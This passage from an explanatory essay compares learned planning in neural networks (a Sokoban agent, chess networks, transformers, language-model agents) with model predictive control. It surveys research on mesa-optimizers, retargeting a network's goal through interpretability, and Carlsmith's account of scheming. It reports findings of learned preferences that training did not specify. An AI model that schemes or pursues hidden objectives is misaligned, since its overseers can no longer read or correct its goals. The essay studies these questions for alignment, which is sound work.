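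Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, all developed the same kinds of path channels and extension kernels. Most also showed the full pattern of mutual suppression. In the original network, this pattern emerged after 19 million of its 2 billion training steps.

The account doesn't yet explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

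### Comparison with a predictive controller

| Part | Predictive controller | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Ordered list of moves and predicted states | Map of directions for boxes and agent |
| Model | Function that predicts the next state | Kernels that encode how a move changes position, with negative values at obstacles |
| Objective | Separate cost function | Strength of the values along a path |
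| Horizon | Fixed number of steps | No fixed number, but about 50 steps in tests |
| Solver | Searches for the plan with the lowest total cost | Extends partial paths from both ends and suppresses weaker ones |
| Replanning | New search after every move | Keeps the old plan, deletes completed moves and revises the rest |

Unlike a controller's model, the network's kernels describe only local changes, such as a box moving one square, and nobody has found a prediction of the complete board in the network. These local changes may be all it needs, since most of the board stays the same after a push. The kernels came to serve as a model through training, whereas MuZero's designers set aside one of its components for that purpose.

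Like dynamic programming, the network works backward from the end, but it never adds up a score for a complete plan. It keeps the strongest path fragments, which form a plan when they join.

Its horizon is also less definite than N. Training used a discount factor (γ) of 0.97, which gives an effective horizon of about 33 steps (1/(1 − γ)). Yet in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Distance on the board imposes a separate limit, because the values along a path fade as it gets longer. On a 40-by-40 version of the level with the dead end, they faded after 10 to 15 squares and the agent failed. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the network's memory by 1.2 let the agent solve the level. This is roughly equivalent to increasing N, but much less reliable. When the kernels were multiplied by 1.4, the plan for the same level got stuck in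 a loop.

After each move, the new picture of the board cancels the part of the path that the agent has completed, and the rest stays in memory. Many predictive controllers similarly start their solver from the previous plan. The 2024 study also examined a network without memory, which must recompute its whole plan from each new picture. In that respect it is closer to receding-horizon control. It solved 59% of the medium-difficulty levels, compared with 77% for the network with memory.

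### A preference that training did not specify

The network's closest equivalent to an objective is the strength of the values along a path. Targets contribute positive values, obstacles contribute negative ones, and the agent follows the strongest path. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to a Q-function, which estimates how good an action is in a given state. A Q-function learned from these rewards should give a longer path a lower value, because training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the values in the path channels don't reflect length. The agent usually takes the shorter route anyway, because a short path usually joins up first.

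To separate the effect of a route's length from how quickly the network completes it, the researchers built a level with two routes to a target, one 7 squares long and the other 13. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, leaving each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route, which arrived with stronger values. When they instead left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter. The longer route's six extra pushes add 0.6 in step penalties, so the first choice was a mistake by the training criterion, though a small one in an artificial situation.

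The network also outputs an estimate of future reward, which the training algorithm uses. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably calculates this by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network contains information about path length but doesn't use it to select a path. Someone watching ordinary games would infer that the agent prefers shorter routes, which is a reasonable description of its behavioral objective. But this preference comes from how quickly paths grow, and no internal score represents it.

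### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as proof that there are mesa-optimizers capable of acting in an environment. The network clearly meets the "mesa" part of the definition, because gradient descent produced its planning process. It is harder to judge whether that process counts as search and whether the network has an explicit objective.

Garriga-Alonso (2023), in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, hypothesized that a network like this would contain candidate plans, each with an evaluation that probes could detect. The 2024 study, which he co-wrote, looked for such evaluations and found none. It defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not do this. The thinking time a level required also had little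 relation to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

The later work, on the same network, explains part of this failure. If the strength of a path is also its evaluation, there is no separate number for a probe to find. Competing paths exist side by side, although they are often fragments. By the standard applied earlier to a solver with time for one iteration, this is a search, because the network compares candidates and moves toward the stronger one. It still doesn't fit the 2024 definition neatly, since the network may discard a route before working out where it leads.

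The Sokoban network's objective is a weaker match. An engineer can edit a controller's cost function separately, but to make the network penalize long routes more heavily, researchers would probably have to alter kernels that also encode how boxes move. The network meets the definition if any internal quantity that ranks the candidates counts as an explicit objective, but not if the objective has to be a separate function.

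The looser reading seems to suit trained networks better, because training does not require their parts to be as separate as an engineer would make them. The conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, attribute only "sort of a value function" to the network. This network is probably the best-documented candidate for a mesa-optimizer, but it would be a poor guide to what a cleanly written mesa-objective looks like.

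### Look-ahead in chess networks

Researchers have also looked for planning in chess networks, such as the one in Leela Chess Zero. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues reported evidence that a chess-playing network had learned to look ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the findings on such networks as look-ahead of a few steps, and Bush and colleagues note that Jenner's team did not investigate whether the network could plan more generally.

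*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that a chess network's learned tendency to favor certain moves, called a prior, can override its look-ahead. A predictive controller has no such conflict, because its solver alone determines the control action. In a network, look-ahead may be only one influence on the output, so finding it doesn't establish that it determines the move.

Look-ahead requires some information about how moves change the position, so these results suggest that the network has at least a partial model and a horizon of a few moves. They don't identify an objective that the network uses to compare lines of play. The chess evidence is much less complete than the evidence from Sokoban, where researchers have traced the whole route from board to plan to action, at least in outline.

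### Regression inside transformers

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can learn a pattern from examples in its input without changing its weights. Von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers do this in some cases by linear regression, which fits a straight-line rule to the examples. In their view, such a transformer is a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself runs an optimization, in this case to minimize the regression error.

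Suppose the input pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, then asks what goes with 3. A network could assume that the output is w times the input and look for the w with the smallest squared error,

(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)² = 5(w − 2)².

At w = 0, the slope of this error is −20. One step of gradient descent that subtracts a tenth of the slope gives w = 2, so the answer is 6. If a transformer's layers carry out steps like this, they are optimizing while they process the input.

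This regression is closer to the written definition than the Sokoban network is in one respect, because its objective is a known formula. But the search is over values of w and produces a prediction. It involves no future actions, so nothing corresponds to a controller's horizon. The fitted rule is a model only in the sense that it relates inputs to outputs. Taufeeque and colleagues object that this kind of regression is not agentic behavior. Skalse's distinction fits well here, since the network would be solving an optimization problem without steering anything in its environment.

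### Planning inside language models

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a good sentence often depends on a word that comes later. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of evidence that a model has planned such a word. A probe may detect information about the word in advance, or researchers may change that information and find that the model then writes something different. Only the second shows that the model uses the information. This distinction mattered in the Sokoban research, where one probe in 2024 predicted the agent's movements fairly well, but using it to edit the network produced the intended change at most 21% of the time.

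In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues provided causal evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. *Where's the Plan?* reports that the place in the text where this model holds its plan appears to move to the line break.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested five open Qwen-3 models of different sizes. It counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In one test, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so a model that already represents "accountant" internally should write "an" first. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently on simple tasks like this.

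The results for rhyming verse were weaker. The models tracked when a line was about to end and what it had to rhyme with, but even the large ones showed no backward planning, in which the intended word shapes the words leading up to it. The researchers observed backward planning when they steered the models toward particular words in prose. It increased with model size, though more slowly than the ability to produce the planned word.

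A representation of "accountant" is more like the end point of a plan than a whole plan. Choosing "an" to precede it requires a little knowledge of which words can follow which, and that knowledge is the closest equivalent to a controller's model. The horizon in these tests ranges from the next word or two to a line of verse. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) likewise describes the evidence for planning during text generation as limited and mostly short-term, although in principle training on next-token prediction should encourage planning over whole sequences.

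None of these findings identifies a score that a language model uses to compare possible continuations. They also concern planning in the network's internal computation, not the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. A model that writes out several options and picks one is searching visibly, but its criterion for choosing may still be hidden. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

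## Whether learned goals and models separate as cleanly as a controller's

An engineer can give the one-number controller a new target by editing one line of its code. For a target t, the stage cost becomes (x − t)² + u². The three-step search then applies u = t/2 − 1.5x, which halves the distance to t at every step. The model and the solver stay the same. The engineer can also read the current target in the code, or add a limit on moves without changing the other parts.

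Learned systems can keep goals and models separate if people build the planner. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) tests planners that score each plan by its distance from the goal in a learned representation. Replacing the final goal with a nearby target from recorded experience let the same frozen models and planners reach goals they had otherwise missed. Searching longer for a plan to reach the final goal didn't help as much.

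A trained network would be much easier to oversee if its goal were as separate from its model as the controller's is. Researchers could read the goal directly instead of inferring it from behavior, which is ambiguous. They could predict the network's actions in new situations, as an engineer can calculate the controller's move from a state of 1,000 without putting the plant in that state. They could also give the network a different goal.

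### Retargeting the search

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes aligning AI systems by replacing their goals in this way, and calls this retargeting the search. The proposal assumes that researchers have very good interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a network computes. Researchers would find the system's internal search process and its internal concept of what it ought to pursue, then direct the search toward that concept.

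If the method worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because people would set the search's objective themselves. They would still have to choose the right target, which is the outer alignment problem. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be catastrophic.

The system must have a concept that matches the intended target, such as what its user wants. Wentworth relies here on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts because of the world's structure. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that such concepts could exist and still be very fuzzy. Wentworth expects that researchers would probably have to write the target in terms of the system's own concepts, and guesses that the user's intention would be easier to express this way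 than human values. The engineer of the one-number plant avoids this difficulty because they decided what x means.

Researchers must also know which internal encoding corresponds to the goal they want, a problem that *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* calls ontology identification. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that it is hard to tell a goal from a more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin, whether from a system's behavior or its internals. A controller's cost function specifies exactly which of the two is the goal, but a probe trained to detect the general goal in a network might respond equally to the specific one.

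In the comments on Wentworth's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah added that other safety methods can use much weaker tools. If two AI systems debate each other, for example, partial evidence about what one is computing may help the other expose a dangerous plan. Retargeting needs a much fuller understanding of the system. Shah also doubted that the systems that matter will contain a search that accepts different goals.

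Even if learned goals and models do separate cleanly, the search has to work well with its new goal. Another commenter uses the chess program Stockfish to argue that it might not. Stockfish combines a search, which could take a new goal, with specialized rules for judging which moves are likely to win. If its goal became to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, neither those rules nor its tables of solved endgames would help.

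The one-number plant can show the same problem. A one-step controller with a terminal cost of 4.236x² acts as well as an unlimited search. If an engineer changes the target in its stage cost from 0 to 4, its behavior doesn't change, because its move affects only the u² term and the terminal cost, which is still centered on 0.

A longer search corrects part of the error. Under the new cost, an unlimited search would hold the plant at 2, as a compromise between being near 4 and using small moves. With the old terminal cost, a two-step search settles at 1.24 and a three-step search at 1.71. (The three-step controller without a terminal cost goes all the way to 4 because its short plans leave out later costs.)

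Wentworth notes that if dangerous intelligence requires a retargetable search, a system without one might not be very dangerous. Demski argues that a system can optimize powerfully for the wrong thing without searching, which is a reason to doubt Wentworth's suggestion.

### One solver for many goals

In a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth argued that training should favor planners that accept many goals. He defined general-purpose search broadly, as a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan that achieves it. Oliver Sourbut replied that this seems to include solving equations by inverting a matrix, and preferred to reserve "search" for methods that weigh proposals. The recursion that computes −12 without comparing candidate moves would probably count as search under Wentworth's definition but not under Sourbut's.

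The main argument is that planning breaks problems into smaller ones. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco or Sacramento. One solver can handle all of these if it accepts any start and end point, while a separate solver for each would take many more parameters. Wentworth thinks training favors compact solutions because they leave more parameters free to vary and so make up a larger share of the networks training could find.

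A general planner also needs shortcuts that work for many goals. It can generate them through problem relaxation, which means ignoring some constraints, solving the easier problem and using the answer as a guide. For example, a planner that ignores the walls of a maze can use the straight-line distance to the exit to help decide which way to explore. The same shortcut works for any start and end point. Wentworth concludes that useful shortcuts depend mostly on the environment and much less on the goal, which is also the reply to the Stockfish objection. This argument seems stronger for route planning than for chess, where the value of a position depends on the player's goal.

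Thane Ruthenis added that agents often meet situations they could not have memorized a response to. Ivan Vendrov, who had argued against inner search, found the point about relaxation persuasive. But he thought the argument from subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same computation repeatedly. Transformers aren't recurrent, but one that reads its own written reasoning can also reuse the same weights many times.

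Vendrov rejected the argument from compactness. He argued that if training left most parameters free, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but they had managed a factor of about 2 before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that half the directions being free would already be a lot.

Shah and Wentworth had different designs in mind. In Wentworth's design, a system forms subgoals and passes them to a search subroutine. Retargeting would change only the "outermost call", which sets the main goal, and leave the system free to choose its own subgoals. Shah had imagined a system that is itself a search, much like a predictive controller. Shah saw no reason for training to keep such a search general, because shortcuts specific to its one goal would make it more efficient.

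Shah accepted the subroutine as a plausible design but still expected trained systems to be more specialized. The exchange also shows a weakness in using MPC as evidence. Engineers keep a controller's cost function separate so that they can retune it. The controller itself needs only one goal, so training a network for a similar job would put little pressure on it to keep that goal separate.

### The cost of running a search

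Vendrov's original argument, in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), is that a search can replace a large set of stored responses, but it takes computation and memory whenever the network runs. The network could use those resources to run a better policy. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model of training includes the optimization power needed to find a search but not the computation and memory needed to run it.

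Shah similarly argued that a model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. The whole-number version of the running example allows 41 moves at each step, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ plans of nine moves and more than 10¹⁶ of ten, so such a model couldn't check every ten-move plan. But that limit rules out only brute-force search. Wentworth objected that Shah seemed to be treating all search as guess-and-check, and the recursion, for example, finds the best first move of a ten-step plan in nine short calculations.

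Shah's better argument is that a network might compare ten plans, or a million, but most of the work would go into generating plans worth comparing. Changing the goal used in the comparison might then achieve little. Dream-MPC's search, for example, made the humanoid run well only when it started from the policy network's plans. If an engineer gave that search a very different goal, it would still start from plans for the old one, and a single small improvement would probably not be enough to make them suit the new goal.

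A comment on Vendrov's post describes search as a continuum. Depth-first search, which works through possible sequences of actions one after another, is at one end, and a thermostat is at the other. Most capable systems could be somewhere in between.

### A test on a small agent

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) reports a direct attempt to retarget a transformer agent with about 5 million parameters. The agent was trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Craftax rewards many achievements, and some require preparation, such as collecting wood before making a pickaxe, so a planner that accepted different goals would be useful there.

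Probes could accurately predict the agent's next achievement from its activations, but probes given only the game's observations did just as well. Adding the probes' learned vectors to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals. The researcher concluded that the agent didn't seem to represent explicit goals. In 2023, Mini and colleagues had been more successful with a maze-solving agent, whose behavior changed when they altered an internal feature related to its goal.

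Changing the Craftax agent's weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on new rewards, such as points only for killing cows or only for placing stone on water. When the researcher copied between 500 and 50,000 of the most-changed parameters into the original agent, it performed as well on the new task as the retrained copy. Copying the parameters for two tasks at once usually made it pursue both.

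Such small edits can redirect even a system with no separate goal, so they suggest one but don't prove it. The stored rule u = −1.5x contains no cost function, yet changing its one number to −2 makes it act like a planner that doesn't penalize moves. Someone has to work out the new number first, and in the Craftax test, retraining found the corresponding changes. The post describes the agent as having "goal-conditioned reflexes" and no long-term planning, and it is unclear how the method could give the agent an arbitrary goal.

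A replaceable goal doesn't imply a search either. The rule u = t/2 − 1.5x accepts any target t but never compares plans.

### Clean and messy goals

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls a system's goal-directedness clean if the system divides into a "goal slot" and an engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. Goal-directedness is messy if it emerges from a tangle of impulses, desires and rules of thumb, each active in particular situations. In a messy system, it is hard to tell which parts are goals and which are beliefs or abilities. Carlsmith isn't fully clear on the distinction himself and thinks of it as a spectrum.

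People seem to rely on both reasoning and habit. They can reason through an unfamiliar task and often do it decently on the first attempt. But they also take a cookie because they walked past the jar, or stay honest without calculating whether honesty will benefit them. Habits can work better than reasoning. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who thinks through every trade, although the same instincts would work badly in another market. Carlsmith therefore expects even somewhat superhuman AI systems to rely partly on such habits.

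Wentworth and Shah disagreed about whether retargeting would work on a person if someone completely understood the brain and could edit it. Wentworth thought it basically would, but that the result would pursue one goal single-mindedly, unlike a normal human. Shah expected it to fail.

In a messy system, abilities may not transfer fully to a new goal. Carlsmith compares two equally capable workers at a factory farm. Fred enjoys the work for its own sake, while Bob loves animals and works there to earn money for animal charities. Bob would probably do the job worse, however hard he tried, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. Changing a messy network's goal might similarly require changes to its habits and patterns of attention.

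MPC is at the clean end of Carlsmith's spectrum, so it is a good comparison for dangers that require a clean goal. Carlsmith thinks scheming may be one of them. A schemer behaves well only while it calculates that this serves another aim, so its good behavior can't consist entirely of habits. But people are messy and still seek power, so a network could differ greatly from a predictive controller and still be dangerous. Carlsmith also suspects that thinking about AI alignment may rely too heavily on idealized agents that maximize a utility function, which is a reason not to treat MPC as typical of what training produces.

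### Goals that resemble world models

In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo (2026) questions whether goals should look like cost functions. Ngo proposes thinking of a goal as the same kind of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea still "fairly inchoate", partly because it isn't clear what a world model is.

Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". The cost x² + u² is global because it scores every state and move, and shallow because it depends on only two simple features. A goal-model, such as an architect's vision of a great cathedral, includes how all the parts should fit together, but it may not measure how far an actual cathedral falls short. The architect can still make changes that seem to bring the building closer to the vision.

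V-JEPA 2-AC is a partial example because it represents its goal photograph in the same form as the present state, although its search still minimizes a single distance. *Aim Short to Reach Far* proves that scoring plans by their distance from the goal can leave a planner stuck even when its predictions are perfect. This fits Ngo's suggestion that steering makes most sense close to the goal. A student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer toward it and first has to choose between different career plans.

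One commenter offers the decision transformer, a network that learns to predict agents' behavior, as a toy model of Ngo's idea. Given a desired outcome, such as winning a game, the network outputs the actions it predicts from an agent that achieves that outcome. Anyone can change the outcome it is given, but the network has no reward function and doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to produce that outcome.

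If learned goals are like this, researchers looking for a function that scores every state could miss them. MPC would still be a useful guide to planning, but a poor guide to how a network represents its objective. The Sokoban network is another reason to expect this, because it ranks paths by their strength and has no separate cost function.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent reads an observation, writes some reasoning, takes an action such as running a command, and reads the result. Like a predictive controller, it can revise its plan after every step. Its assigned goal is in the prompt, where anyone can read and replace it, so in one sense the agent is already easy to retarget.

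A language model's prompt doesn't assign a score to every plan, as a controller's cost function does, and training also affects how the model uses the prompt. No single place in the network is known to store the cost function that results from both. A controller's action is by construction the first move of its plan, but a language model computes its action after reading the plan it wrote and may not follow it.

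*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines how written reasoning affects a model's actions in a grid world. Editing the reasoning strongly changed which actions the model preferred. However, the preferences settled well before the reasoning ended, so the last part probably contributed little to the choice. Editing a hidden representation that predicted how decisive the model would be had much less effect than editing the reasoning.

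*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for the parts of a language model that select its next subgoal. The researchers copy internal states from another run into 250 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, and check whether the model switches to the subgoal they predicted. They used this broader set of heads because it had shown a stronger causal influence in earlier tests. Even a perfectly reliable transfer would change only the next subgoal, without revealing how the model chooses between subgoals.

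### Goal-directedness in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioral tests with probes. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, is a fairly small OpenAI model. It received a complete map as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids they had generated, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes.

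All of the agent's moves were optimal in open rooms, but only 67% were optimal in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal.

The agent also moved toward useless keys. In grids without a door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a key, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those tests, compared with 75.5% when the key was absent. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, training gave it a preference that isn't in the prompt, and changing the prompt might not remove that preference.

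Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe to reconstruct the map from the network's internal numbers, taken before the network began to reason. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was less reliable about walls. They judged each of the agent's moves against both the real grid and the decoded map.

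| Wall density | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open room) | 100% | 94.6% | – |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Across all grids, 58% of the agent's mistakes were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of its failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. A controller with a wrong factor in its model fails similarly, minimizing the right cost with wrong predictions. The evidence is weaker for the agent, because about 87% of its moves overall were optimal on the real grid, compared with 83% on the decoded map. Some of the 58% could also be chance. In fairly open grids, two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so even an unrelated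 map would make some mistakes look right.

Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the first move right 42% of the time and all of the first five right 7% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guessing. After the reasoning, its accuracy on the first move rose to 66%, but it did worse on sequences of five or more. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell, from 75% to 60%. A controller's solver, by contrast, finishes with a complete plan. The language model's longer plan may still be in its written reasoning, which it can read again at the next step.

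Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the agent's behavior by replacing internal values with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This worked only when they replaced values in all layers together, either at the text positions where the model reads the grid or at those just before it outputs an action. They could roughly locate the goal by probing a single layer, but editing a single layer at the same positions didn't redirect the agent. In a March 2026 summary, they describe their results as largely correlational.
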